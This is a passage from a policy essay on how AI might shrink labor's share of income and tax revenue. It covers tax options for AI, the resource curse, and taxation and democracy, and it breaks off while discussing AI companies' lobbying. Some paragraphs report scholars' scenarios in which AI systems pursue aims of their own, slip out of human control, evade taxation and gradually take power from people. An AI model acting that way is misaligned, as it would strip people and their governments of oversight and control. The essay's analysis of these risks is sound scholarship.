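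American governments now collect 25.6 percent of GDP in taxes. By the formula, a tax on wages alone could raise that much as long as labor gets at least 29 percent of output. For the average OECD country, the minimum is about 41 percent. No government would want to be near these limits, since it would be taking more than three quarters of everyone's pay. In the extreme scenario for 2030 that Korinek and Jones modeled, the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent. If American governments kept taxing wages at today's rate of 25 cents per dollar, that fall would reduce their revenue by 3.75 percent of output, or about $1.2 trillion a year at the economy's current size.

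The formula gives revenue as a share of output, not as an amount. If AI made the economy ten times larger, a government that collected 9.5 percent of output from wages would have far more money than it has today. Korinek and Lockwood accept this but add that most measures of social welfare put weight on inequality, so a government would still want to tax the income that had moved to capital.

### Could growth make up for the loss?

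ITIF, a Washington think tank that doubts the labor share will fall steeply, thinks economic growth will protect the tax base. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, its paper on the subject, starts from a labor share of 57 percent and federal revenue of about $4.7 trillion. With normal growth and an unchanged labor share, revenue rises to $4.9 trillion the next year. Revenue would fall below its starting level only if the labor share dropped to about 52 percent in that single year. For revenue to stay below its starting level for a decade, the labor share would have to fall to about 21 percent by the tenth year. ITIF considers this close to impossible because the share has fallen by only about 0.1 percentage points a year over 73 years.

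The model is simple enough to reproduce. Total revenue is about 17 percent of GDP, and ITIF also assumes a 17 percent tax on labor income, so the two rates cancel out. Revenue after n years equals its starting level when the labor share has fallen by 1 − 1/(1 + growth)^n. ITIF's results match growth of about 4.5 percent a year, the rate at which American GDP grew from 2004 to 2024 before adjusting for inflation. But inflation also raises what the government pays for salaries, medicine and pensions. After inflation, the economy grew by about 2 percent a year.

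The table gives the labor share at which revenue falls below its starting level under other assumptions. The 22 percent tax rate is the one the bookkeeper paid.

| Assumptions | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF's: 4.5% growth, lost wages taxed at 17% | 52% | 21% |
| 2% growth, lost wages taxed at 17% | 55% | 39% |
| 2% growth, lost wages taxed at 22% | 55% | 43% |
| 2% growth, lost wages taxed at 22%, new profits taxed at 10% | 54% | 31% |

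The last row corrects an assumption in ITIF's model that weakens ITIF's own case. The model counts no extra tax on the income that moves from workers to owners, although the government would collect some.

ITIF's test is also weak, because a government whose revenue does not grow for ten years is in serious trouble. In ITIF's figures, revenue frozen at $4.7 trillion would shrink from 17 to 11 percent of GDP. Federal revenue grew in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, but spending grew faster. The deficit for the year was $1.99 trillion, the largest in five years, partly because of tariff refunds and record interest on more than $40 trillion of debt, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026).

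ITIF's case is stronger on how likely a collapse is. Employees' share of American income has fallen by about 0.7 points a year since 2021, which is seven times the long-run average but far less than five points a year. Ten more years of 0.7-point declines would cost the federal government about 1.5 percent of GDP, or some $480 billion a year at the economy's current size, before counting new taxes on profits. That is about a quarter of the 2026 deficit.

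### From wages to spending, and then to AI itself

Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to need other taxes as labor's share shrinks, and they think the best replacement is a consumption tax, such as a VAT. They prove that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a wage tax plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. Under a 25 percent sales tax, someone who earns $100 can buy $80 worth of goods, the same as under a 20 percent wage tax. Unlike the wage tax, the sales tax also applies when a rich person spends an old fortune.

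They prefer a consumption tax to a tax on the returns from saving because it doesn't make saving less attractive. At 5 percent a year, $100 grows to $432 in thirty years. A 20 percent tax on each year's return cuts the growth rate to 4 percent, so the saver ends up with $324. That buys a quarter less, while someone who spends the $100 today pays none of this tax. A constant consumption tax takes the same fraction of both purchases. In their model, any system that taxes the normal return on capital (the return investors need before they will invest) could be replaced by one that leaves everybody better off.

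In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a consumption tax could rise almost without limit in an economy where nobody works, because people can't respond by working less. The government could then pay everyone the same amount from the proceeds. In reality, people would evade the tax or make more things at home. If that limits the rate, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on ordinary profits as a second-best way to reduce inequality. They estimate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent to replace all its present taxes.

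A consumption tax does little to address the worry that AI developers will gain too much political power. A founder with $20 billion in shares who spends $50 million a year pays the tax on only 0.25 percent of the fortune each year. The founder can use the rest to control a company or fund election campaigns, neither of which counts as consumption. In Korinek and Lockwood's ideal economy, everyone consumes the same amount, but ownership could still be very unequal.

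They describe a related problem in what they call the second stage, when AI systems produce most of the economy's output and also use most of it to build more AI. This could happen because the owners are a few people who already have everything they want to buy, or because the systems pursue aims of their own. Taxes on wages and on human consumption would then both raise little, so the government would have to tax AI capital directly.

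Korinek and Lockwood compare AI capital to a growing tree that people can harvest now or leave to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax takes a fraction of the capital each year equal to the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 percent, regardless of how productive AI is. Suppose AI capital worth $100 trillion grows by 20 percent in a year. The government takes 4 percent of the $120 trillion, or $4.8 trillion, which leaves 15 percent more capital than the year before. If people are less willing to wait for a much richer future, the best rate in Korinek and Lockwood's example rises to about 11 percent.

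Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, thinks tax systems need less rebuilding than this suggests. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he points out that most rich countries already have VAT, and that Americans can deduct many kinds of saving, which makes their income tax resemble a consumption tax. Taxes on dividends, capital gains and corporate profits are also common. In the published version of their paper, Korinek and Lockwood credit Weinzierl on this point and agree that existing systems are fairly well placed in some ways.

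Weinzierl gives a reason to tax capital that the model leaves out. A tax on the owners of AI might reduce investment somewhat, but it could also persuade everyone else that the economic system is legitimate, which Weinzierl thinks could be worth far more. Weinzierl worries most about people who lose their careers, and doubts that a universal basic income would be enough for them. Instead, the government could subsidize work that people find meaningful but that the market doesn't pay for. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs that supports tying payments to work only if work has benefits, such as social contact or political stability, that people don't take into account when they decide whether to work.

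On the second stage, Weinzierl asks why AI systems that people no longer control would let anyone tax them. The harvesting model does not answer this question because it assumes the government can collect the tax.

### When the developer is in another country

The United States can at least try to tax the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic. Most other countries buy AI from American companies, so when wages shrink they lose wage taxes without gaining profits to tax. Their loss can also be larger because they tax wages more than the United States does. In the average OECD country, income tax and social security contributions take about 35 percent of what an employer pays for a typical single worker.

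Suppose an employer in such a country replaces $100 of pay with an AI system from an American developer. The employer pays corporate tax on whatever it saves, at 21.2 percent, the average rate that Regfollower, a tax news site, reports from OECD statistics. The last column shows the tax on the AI fee that would make up for the lost revenue if the employer paid the same fee as before.

| Fee paid abroad | Employer's extra profit | Tax on that profit | Net loss of revenue | Tax on the fee that would replace it |
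|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $80 | $17.00 | $18.00 | 90% |
| $60 | $40 | $8.50 | $26.50 | 44% |
| $100 | $0 | $0 | $35.00 | 35% |

Competition among developers therefore helps foreign treasuries as well as foreign employers, because more of the money stays where the local government can tax it. But it also makes a tax on AI a poor remedy, because the government would have to take almost all of a $20 fee. Taxing the employer's extra profit would work better, though recovering the full $35 would require a rate of about 44 percent.

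Corporate tax is a fragile replacement, especially for poorer countries. It supplies an average of 17.8 percent of tax revenue across 131 countries and territories, and multinational companies pay almost half of it. VAT is more reliable. The bookkeeping firm's household clients pay it on the price of the accounts, whether a person or an American AI system prepared them. Many countries also charge VAT when their residents buy a foreign chatbot subscription, although business customers can reclaim it.

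#### The global minimum tax

More than a hundred governments agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent for multinational companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a company pays less than 15 percent on its profits in one country, another country where it operates can collect the difference. This makes moving profits to a tax haven less attractive. But the rule doesn't give the country where the customers live a right to tax the profits, so if an American developer books its profit at home and pays 21 percent, a European government collects nothing from the minimum tax.

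Even where the tax applies, companies can exempt profits equal to a small percentage of their payroll and of the value of their buildings and equipment. The rate will be 5 percent once the transition period ends, so a company could exempt $500 million of profit a year for a $10 billion data center. In January 2026 the participating governments also agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the main rules that let other countries collect the difference when a group's profits are taxed below the minimum. Each country can still charge the minimum on profits that these groups book there.

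A separate OECD plan would have let the countries where customers are tax a quarter of the largest multinationals' profits above 10 percent of revenue, but governments never brought it into force. It would have raised nothing from Anthropic anyway, because the company's operating profit was only about 8 percent of revenue in its best quarter of 2026.

#### Digital services taxes

Several countries now tax large technology companies' revenue instead of waiting for a share of their profits. France, Italy and Spain introduced digital services taxes of 3 percent, and Britain one of 2 percent, on what these companies earn from local users. These taxes raise money even if the company reports a loss. But governments designed them for advertising, online marketplaces and social networks, so most sales of AI subscriptions and model access fall outside them. Extending them to AI at 3 percent would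 bring in 60 cents on a $20 fee, against a net loss of $18.

The US government regards these taxes as discrimination against American companies. Canada dropped its own in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A country that depends on American AI systems as well as American trade would find it even harder to insist on such a tax.

### Taxes on tokens, compute and rents

Korinek and Lockwood divide proposed AI taxes into those on things people consume and those on things firms use in production. They favor token taxes (taxes on the text, images or video that AI generates) while labor's share is falling, provided that only final consumers pay them. Governments could collect them through existing VAT or sales tax systems. The same goes for digital services taxes. A tax on compute or robots falls on capital, so it discourages firms from investing. Korinek and Lockwood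 would use it mainly in the second stage, when AI capital is the only large tax base left.

These taxes would raise little at present. A 10 percent tax on OpenAI's and Anthropic's worldwide revenue from businesses and consumers would bring in about $13 billion a year. The federal government collected $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025), so the tax would add a quarter of one percent to federal revenue. Taxing only sales to consumers, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, would raise much less, since Anthropic sells mostly to businesses.

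A fixed tax per token would also be hard to set. In 2025 a tax of $1 per million input tokens would have added 10 percent to the price of OpenAI's o3 model and 80 percent to that of GPT-5. Companies could avoid the tax by running open-weight models on their own computers, where the tax office would have trouble counting tokens.

A tax on AI that firms use in production can be justified even if it raises little revenue. In the example where a union contract fixed the bookkeeper's pay, buying the AI system saved the firm $5,000 and cost the country $10,000. A tax of a little more than $5,000 on the system would have prevented the loss. In work cited by Korinek and Lockwood, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue more broadly that such taxes can steer companies toward inventing tools that help workers instead of replacing them, but they find that this stops working once labor has lost most of its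 value. In practice, the tax office can't easily tell a wasteful replacement from one that saves the country money.

#### Taxing rents

Economists with very different views like taxes on rent because they don't stop anyone from working or investing. If a developer would build a model for a 10 percent return but earns 50 percent, the government could in principle take most of the difference without stopping the project.

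A tax on companies' cash flow automatically falls only on returns above the normal return that investors need. Suppose a developer pays $100 for a server, investors need a return of 5 percent, and the tax rate is 21 percent. The developer deducts the $100 at once, which saves it $21. If the server brings in $105 a year later, the developer pays $22.05 in tax, which equals the $21 plus 5 percent interest, so the government gains nothing overall. If the server brings in $150, the developer pays $31.50, and the government's gain of $9.45 is 21 percent of the $45 above the normal return.

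Immediate deductions for servers are therefore less of a giveaway than they appear in the year a company claims them. They turn the corporate tax into something close to a tax on rent. But a cash-flow tax should not also allow deductions for interest. American law allows both within limits. As a result, Korinek and Lockwood note, the effective tax on a debt-financed investment can be negative, which amounts to a subsidy.

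It is hard to tell which profits are rent. A developer that earns 50 percent on one model may have spent as much on three that failed, and taxing only the successful one would discourage the next attempt. Korinek and Lockwood's safest examples of rent come from things that nobody can make more of, such as land, radio spectrum or a unique set of data. Chip makers' monopoly profits also qualify.

Rent taxes also raise little money if there are few rents to tax. If competition keeps the price of AI close to its cost, the government has to tax ordinary profits or consumption instead. Anthropic's share price in early December implied that investors expected profits of about $87 billion a year. A 50 percent tax on all those profits would raise about $44 billion, less than 1 percent of federal receipts. Governments could also own shares in AI companies through public wealth funds, or accept developers'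 promises to share exceptional profits.

### California's vote on a billionaire tax

Most of the wealth AI has created so far is in unsold shares. Taxes on income, consumption or tokens don't apply to it yet, but a wealth tax would. Korinek and Lockwood's theory gives some support to a one-time, unexpected tax on existing wealth, because people can't go back and save less. Korinek and Lockwood set the idea aside as impractical, since people might see the tax as expropriation and expect the government to repeat it.

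Californians voted on such a tax in November 2026. Proposition 40 would have charged residents worth more than $1 billion a one-time tax of 5 percent of their wealth, mostly to pay for health care. SEIU-UHW, the health workers' union behind it, said the tax would raise $100 billion. Voters rejected it by 52.8 to 47.2 percent in the count on November 9 (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). Opponents spent $378 million, which was more than ten times as much as supporters spent but less than 0.4 percent of what the union expected the tax to raise.

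Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, and the state's largest teachers' union opposed California's proposed billionaire tax. They argued that a one-time tax wouldn't fix the state's finances, and opponents warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their yearly income tax. In June the union backing the tax had offered to cut the rate to 2 percent, but talks with Newsom's office failed, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

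Voters in the same election were much more supportive of taxes on high incomes. Californians extended a higher rate on incomes above $371,000, Washington State kept a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted a rate of 8.4 percent above the same threshold. These taxes raise money from AI fortunes only when the owners receive income or sell shares.

Californians also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets. The union plans to try again in 2028, but the legislature can't override the ban, so voters would first have to lift it.

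## History and field experiments on taxation, labor and democracy

A government that loses wage taxes can replace them with other taxes, but different people would pay. The argument about AI developers ends with the claim that governments answer to the people whose work and taxes they need, so workers would lose influence once a government no longer needed them. Economists and political scientists have tested versions of this idea in studies of European voting reforms, oil states and a city in Congo.

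### Why a ruler would share power

Suppose a king wants 30 silver coins from every landowner and every merchant. Landowners can't move their fields, so they pay. The king is also fighting a war that costs each merchant 20 coins in lost trade. A merchant can move to a foreign port for 10 coins, so during the war he would rather leave than pay more than that. If the king makes peace, the merchants will stay and pay all 30. Both groups then pay the same tax, but only the merchants have changed royal policy, because they could leave.

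Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, modeled bargains of this kind, with the rise of parliaments in western Europe in mind. In their model, a ruler gives way on policy only if the ruler needs revenue and taxpayers can put it out of reach. Taxpayers get better terms the more easily they can move their wealth, and paying a lot of tax brings no influence by itself. Bates and Lien also use the model to explain how parts of the private sector can gain control over public policy, which they regard as both an origin of democracy and a limit on it.

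Taxes on wages provide roughly half of American tax revenue, but employers withhold most of the tax from paychecks, and few workers could move abroad to avoid it. In this model, workers therefore resemble the landowners and have less influence to lose than their share of tax revenue suggests. AI developers resemble the merchants, because they can choose which state or country to build their next data center in. A government that replaced wage taxes with taxes on AI developers would be bargaining with taxpayers who could threaten to leave much more credibly.

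Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites extended the vote as a concession to people who might otherwise revolt. Suppose the rich receive 40 percent of a country's income and a revolution would destroy 30 percent of the economy. If the poor won and took everything that was left, they would have 70 percent of the old income, up from 60 percent. In general, the poor gain from a revolution when the rich's share of income is larger than the share of the economy that the fighting would destroy.

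The rich could pay the poor not to revolt, but revolution is possible only in some years, such as after a famine or a lost war, and the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. If the poor have the vote, a majority can go on taxing the rich in quiet years. So the rich extend the vote when the poor would gain from revolting, the poor wouldn't believe a promise of money, and putting down the revolt would be worse for the rich than sharing power.

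None of these conditions requires the poor to have jobs. If their share of income fell to 20 percent, they would gain even from a revolution that destroyed three quarters of the economy. A falling labor share alone therefore makes the rich more likely to make concessions in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Workers lose their leverage if the rich can defeat a revolt cheaply, for instance with automated police, or if the revolt relies on a general strike and machines can keep the economy running.

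### Strikes, wars and the vote

In 1830 farm laborers in southern England rioted and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted these riots within 10 kilometers of each of 244 English constituencies. At the election of 1831, constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of voting reform, and Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the next year. This fits the idea that voters supported reform because they feared unrest. But the act gave the vote mainly to middle-class householders, and most farm laborers did not get it until 1884.

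General strikes sometimes won voting rights. A strike in Belgium in 1893 won the vote for all adult men within days, although men with property or education got up to three votes each. Belgian workers struck again in 1902 and won nothing, and equal votes for men came only after the First World War. In Finland, a general strike against Russian rule in 1905 led to a parliament for which all adults, including women, could vote from 1906.

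The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war made European states depend on their people, because rulers needed more taxes and recruits than they could get by force alone. Britain's electorate grew from about 8 million to more than 21 million in 1918, partly because Parliament could hardly deny the vote to returning soldiers. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-old men to fight in Vietnam. Prussia is a strong counterexample, because it conscripted men of every class for a century, yet until 1918 its voting system gave the votes of the richest taxpayers many times the weight of those of the poorest.

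Other people won the vote without threatening anyone. New Zealand's women got it in 1893 after years of petitions. Adam Przeworski compared extensions of the vote around the world and concluded that governments usually admitted poorer men when they feared unrest, and women when parties expected to gain from their votes. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict between the rich and the poor in just over half of them. So the threat of revolt and the need for soldiers are common causes of democracy, but far from the only ones. These studies explain how people gained the vote, and people wouldn't necessarily lose it if the original reason for granting it disappeared.

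### Oil and dictatorship

A government with large oil fields can fund itself without taxing or employing many people. Scholars of Iran and the Arab monarchies coined the term "rentier state" for a government funded mainly by income from resources like oil. They suspected that such a government could ignore its citizens because it needed little from them.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that exported more oil were more authoritarian, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Other minerals had a similar effect, but other commodities did not. Ross found at least some support for three explanations: oil lets a government keep taxes low and buy loyalty, it pays for police and soldiers, and it makes a country rich without the schooling and new kinds of work that usually lead people to demand democracy. Only the explanation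 about low taxes bears directly on the idea that governments listen to those who pay for them.

Hundreds of studies followed. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviewed them and found robust evidence that oil makes dictatorships last longer. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had become a lasting democracy since 1960. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil reduces democracy.

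#### The same countries over two centuries

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo suspected that oil did not cause this pattern. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and something else in a country's history might explain both its oil dependence and its politics. Their 2011 study compared each country with itself at different times between 1800 and 2006. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, eight grew less democratic as their resource income rose, 19 grew more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

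Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They pointed out that tracking only oil countries can't show oil's effect, because most of the world became more democratic after the 1970s. Oil countries became more democratic too, but by much less. The table gives a country's chance of becoming democratic in any one year, by oil income per person in 2007 dollars.

| Period | Oil income under $100 | Oil income over $100 | Oil income under $500 | Oil income over $500 |
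|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% | 1.26% | 1.22% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Up to 1980, oil made no visible difference to whether dictatorships became democratic. If the transition rates for 1981–2002 had stayed constant over those 22 years, a dictatorship with less than $100 of oil income per person would have had a 56 percent chance of becoming democratic, compared with 29 percent for one with more than $100 and 15 percent for one with more than $500.

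Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received oil profits. Until the 1960s, seven Western companies controlled most of the world's oil trade and kept much of the profit. Between 1973 and 1976, the governments of oil countries seized many of these companies' assets. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. They argue that this money helped dictators resist the demands for democracy that brought down other regimes in the 1980s, but say they can't prove it because the data on nationalization are too poor.

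Their estimates also depend on when they assume the change took place. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Even among countries with oil after 1984, where the effect is clearest, oil accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in the scores.

Ross thinks that any effect of dictatorship on oil wealth would hide the resource curse, because companies avoid drilling in badly governed countries. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometer as poor countries do. On balance, Andersen and Ross have the better argument about dictatorships after 1980. It is less clear why oil has this effect, and Ross (2018), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reports considerable disagreement about the mechanisms.

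So far, companies rather than governments receive the money that AI earns. This resembles the period before the 1970s, when oil had no measurable effect on democracy in the countries that produced it. A government that taxed AI profits heavily to replace wage taxes would look more like the oil states after 1973. But oil companies' profits still had political effects that do not show up in the averages. After Iran nationalized its British-owned oil industry in 1951, the American and British intelligence services helped overthrow its prime minister.

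The Gulf monarchies have gone furthest in doing without their citizens' labor. Foreigners make up almost nine tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work. Citizens receive public jobs and generous benefits but have little say in government. The economy would stop without the foreign workers, but they have even less say, because the government can deport any of them and employers can hire others. Workers who are needed as a group have little power if each is easy to replace and they can't organize.

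#### Why Norway is different

Norway is the standard exception. It found large oil reserves in 1969, after more than sixty years as an independent democracy. It already had a capable civil service with little corruption, working courts and a press that watched the government. Oil has supplied roughly 30 percent of the state's revenue, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and Norway saves much of the money in a public fund.

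Norway may have stayed democratic because it was a democracy before it had oil. If so, other established democracies should be fairly safe, however much revenue AI companies bring in. Another possible explanation is that Norway never stopped needing its people, since most adults still work and pay income tax and a 25 percent VAT. In that case, a country where wages had nearly disappeared would not have the same protection. Norway had both advantages, so its example alone can't show which explanation is right.

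### What people do when a government starts taxing them

Comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effects of taxation from oil's other effects. Experiments can do this on a small scale, by taxing some people and not others, or by giving groups different information about where public money comes from.

Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, ran an experiment with 1,863 people in Indonesia as part of a public awareness campaign. It compared their reactions to government income from taxes and from windfalls such as oil or aid. A second set of treatments varied the information they received. According to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*, Paler found that people were more motivated to monitor and punish their government when they paid taxes. The experiment changed how people thought about public money but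 did not change their tax bills. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications, records that other researchers reran the analysis with Paler's data and code and reproduced seven of eight claims.

The Congolese experiment used a real tax. In 2016 the provincial government of Kasaï Central started collecting property tax from ordinary households in the city of Kananga, most of which had never paid a formal tax. The city's 356 neighborhoods had more than 27,000 properties, and the government randomly chose which neighborhoods its collectors would visit. The collectors went door to door, registered owners, wrote a tax number on a wall of each house and asked for payment on the spot. In the other neighborhoods, owners were still supposed to pay at the tax ministry, but almost nobody did.

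Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* found that the share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 to 11.6 percent after the tax collectors' visits. The share of residents who attended town hall meetings with officials or left an anonymous evaluation of the government in a drop box downtown also rose, from about 16 to 21 percent. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the visits, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

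People who paid were no more likely to take part than people who didn't, so the effect didn't come from a feeling that paying had earned them a say. Weigel found that the evidence best fit bargaining. People whom the collectors had registered but who hadn't yet paid were especially likely to take part, and most comments at the meetings were demands for something in return. One resident complained that the government did nothing about erosion, "so why should we pay?" This is close to Bates and Lien's model, in which a household that can refuse to pay can use that threat to bargain. But some people who had already paid, and so given up that threat, also took part. Weigel also found signs that people came to see the state as more capable, which may have made attending seem more worthwhile.

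The experiment is weaker evidence about a rich country where AI reduces wages. It measured what residents demanded, and the government was free to ignore them. ICTD, a research center on taxation, notes that the experiment concerned the first tax people had ever faced and can't show what later increases would do. It also notes that 75 percent of those who came to the meetings were men. The experiment added taxpayers, whereas AI would remove taxpayers who already have the vote and decades of practice in using it. Nobody has run an experiment that randomly stops taxing some people to test whether they lose interest in politics.

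IGC's *Can participatory budgeting build government legitimacy and tax revenues in weak states?* reports that online town halls in Sierra Leone led people to see the government as more legitimate, but only its supporters paid more tax as a result. If that is typical, a government has less to gain from consulting its opponents than the idea of a tax bargain suggests.

### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine (2025) apply this history to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*, comparing AI that can do most human work to oil. Both take a lot of capital to develop, are controlled by a few companies and countries, and can earn money for their owners without many workers. Drago and Laine argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring them a return, as workers and taxpayers, and can threaten their hold on power, through votes or revolt. Governments build schools partly because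 educated workers pay more tax. If AI companies supplied the tax instead, educating everyone would cost money without bringing in more revenue.

They think AI would be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. An oil state still needs people as soldiers, officials and engineers, and AI could eventually replace them too. They doubt that governments would use AI profits to pay everyone an income, because a country that taxed its AI companies for this purpose might fall behind its rivals.

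Drago and Laine also suggest that a country is in danger when its revenue depends on AI companies the way oil states' revenue depends on oil. The United States is far from that point. Corporate tax from all industries supplies less than a tenth of American tax revenue. Even if the labor share dropped by 15 points, as in the extreme scenario for 2030, taxes on wages would still raise more than a third of what American governments collect now.

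Drago and Laine's own evidence on oil is mixed. They cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Each country had a single autocratic ruler from the 1970s on. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which persuades some autocrats to buy support with welfare. This explanation fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model better than the idea that rulers serve only people who pay tax. Drago and Laine respond that autocrats can withdraw such welfare when the threat passes, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove the threat permanently.

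A reader commenting on an online edition of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for either to prove much about institutions. The reader also finds it implausible that AI would become able to do every job and then stop improving before it became dangerous in other ways.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument, in which no company or ruler has to plan anything. They distinguish two reasons why economies and governments serve people reasonably well. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also serve people as a side effect of needing them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this matters more than we notice, because we have never seen it missing. For governments, they describe three ways in which AI could end the need:

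- **Taxes.** Like Drago and Laine, they expect governments that live on AI profits to gain little from productive citizens.
- **Force.** A government can't antagonize the people its police and soldiers come from too badly, and soldiers can refuse orders. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both limits, and might let a government stop protests before they started.
- **Law.** If AI systems draft and interpret laws, the rules could become too complicated for citizens or even politicians to follow.

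In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime falls, public services improve and people still vote, but important decisions no longer depend on what they want. Competition pushes countries toward this outcome, since a country that keeps people in charge of defense or regulation may lose ground to one that doesn't. Changes in the economy and in government can also reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing policy, which can let them replace more workers.

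This argument differs from the worry about AI developers because Kulveit and colleagues think power could pass to the AI systems themselves, in which case even the companies' founders would lose it. Taking the founders' money would then not be enough. However, Kulveit and colleagues offer little direct evidence beyond oil states and the history of European state-building.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of this kind for assuming that technology advances without interruption while people gradually lose control. People would probably resist long before the process was complete, as residents near planned data centers already do. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats a collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk (unlikely but very bad) and thinks AI could also bring abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

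### Can people who don't work keep their power?

Most pensioners do no paid work, yet they are among the most powerful groups in democracies, which is a counterexample to the idea that political influence depends on work. About 75 percent of Americans aged 65 or over voted in 2024, compared with about 48 percent of those under 25. The US government spends around $1.6 trillion a year on Social Security, mostly on retired people, and politicians who propose cutting it usually lose support.

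Pensioners depend on other people's work, but working voters support pensions because they expect to receive one and because pensioners paid in while they worked. A generation that never had jobs could not claim to have paid in. Its position might be closer to that of poor parents without work, who vote less and whom many other voters consider undeserving. In 1996 Congress put time limits and work requirements on their cash benefits. That year, 68 of every 100 poor American families with children received these benefits, and by the early 2020s about 21 did.

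This comparison doesn't support the stronger claim, though. Both groups live without wages and differ mostly in numbers, turnout and what other voters think of them. If AI put most people out of work, they would be a majority and could vote themselves an income in a country with honest elections. They would also be much harder to dismiss as lazy. The danger is greater if AI leaves perhaps a fifth of the workforce without jobs while the rest still see themselves as taxpayers paying to support them.

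Oil has also rarely ended established democracies. In Ross's 2015 review, some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and a few find that it strengthens rich democracies with good institutions and undermines others. Andersen and Ross agree that oil has no average effect on democracies. Drago and Laine themselves cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but countries that were already quite democratic did not. Venezuela is a partial exception. Its democracy survived on oil money for four decades, then broke down after 1999 under presidents who spent it on their supporters.

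Supporters of the essays can answer that no established democracy has ever been able to do without most of its people. Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy collapsed in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. That is reassuring if wealth itself protects democracy, because AI would make countries richer. But nearly all of those countries were rich because of their people's skills. The oil monarchies are almost the only countries to have become rich without relying on their citizens' skills, and they have stayed autocratic. This is the best argument for taking the essays seriously, but if AI would affect democracies in a way that oil never did, the evidence from oil can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be.

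A government can also tax and regulate AI companies that operate on its territory. In the 1970s, governments much weaker than the American one took control of their oil from some of the largest companies in the world. They could do so because an oil field can't be moved. Finished data centers can't be moved either, but their chips wear out within a few years, and the owners can install the replacements elsewhere. The United States also has the companies' headquarters, their staff and most of their investors, which gives it more power over them than any other country has.

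Whether people without work could keep their power depends most on who carries out a government's decisions. Votes matter because officials count them honestly and because soldiers and police obey whoever won. A ruler who wanted to ignore an election today would have to persuade thousands of these people, even if the government no longer got any revenue from wages. If AI systems did the policing and administration, the few people who controlled those systems could ignore the result. Automating armies, police forces and civil services therefore probably threatens democracy more than a fall in the labor share does, and it could happen while most people still had jobs.

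## The record of AI companies' political influence and of governments' power over them

AI developers could influence a government by lobbying it, by funding election campaigns, or by becoming suppliers that it can't easily replace. Researchers have studied lobbying and campaign money for decades, mostly in the United States, and they disagree about how much influence either one provides.

### What money buys in American politics

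In *Political Power and Market Power* (2024), Cowgill, Prat and Valletti tested whether companies that gain market power also seek political power. They matched American mergers from 1999 to 2017 with the companies' federal lobbying and campaign contributions. After the average merger, the companies spent $70,000 to $180,000 more on lobbying per half-year, an increase of 15 to 35 percent. Their campaign contributions rose by $4,000 to $10,000, but this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

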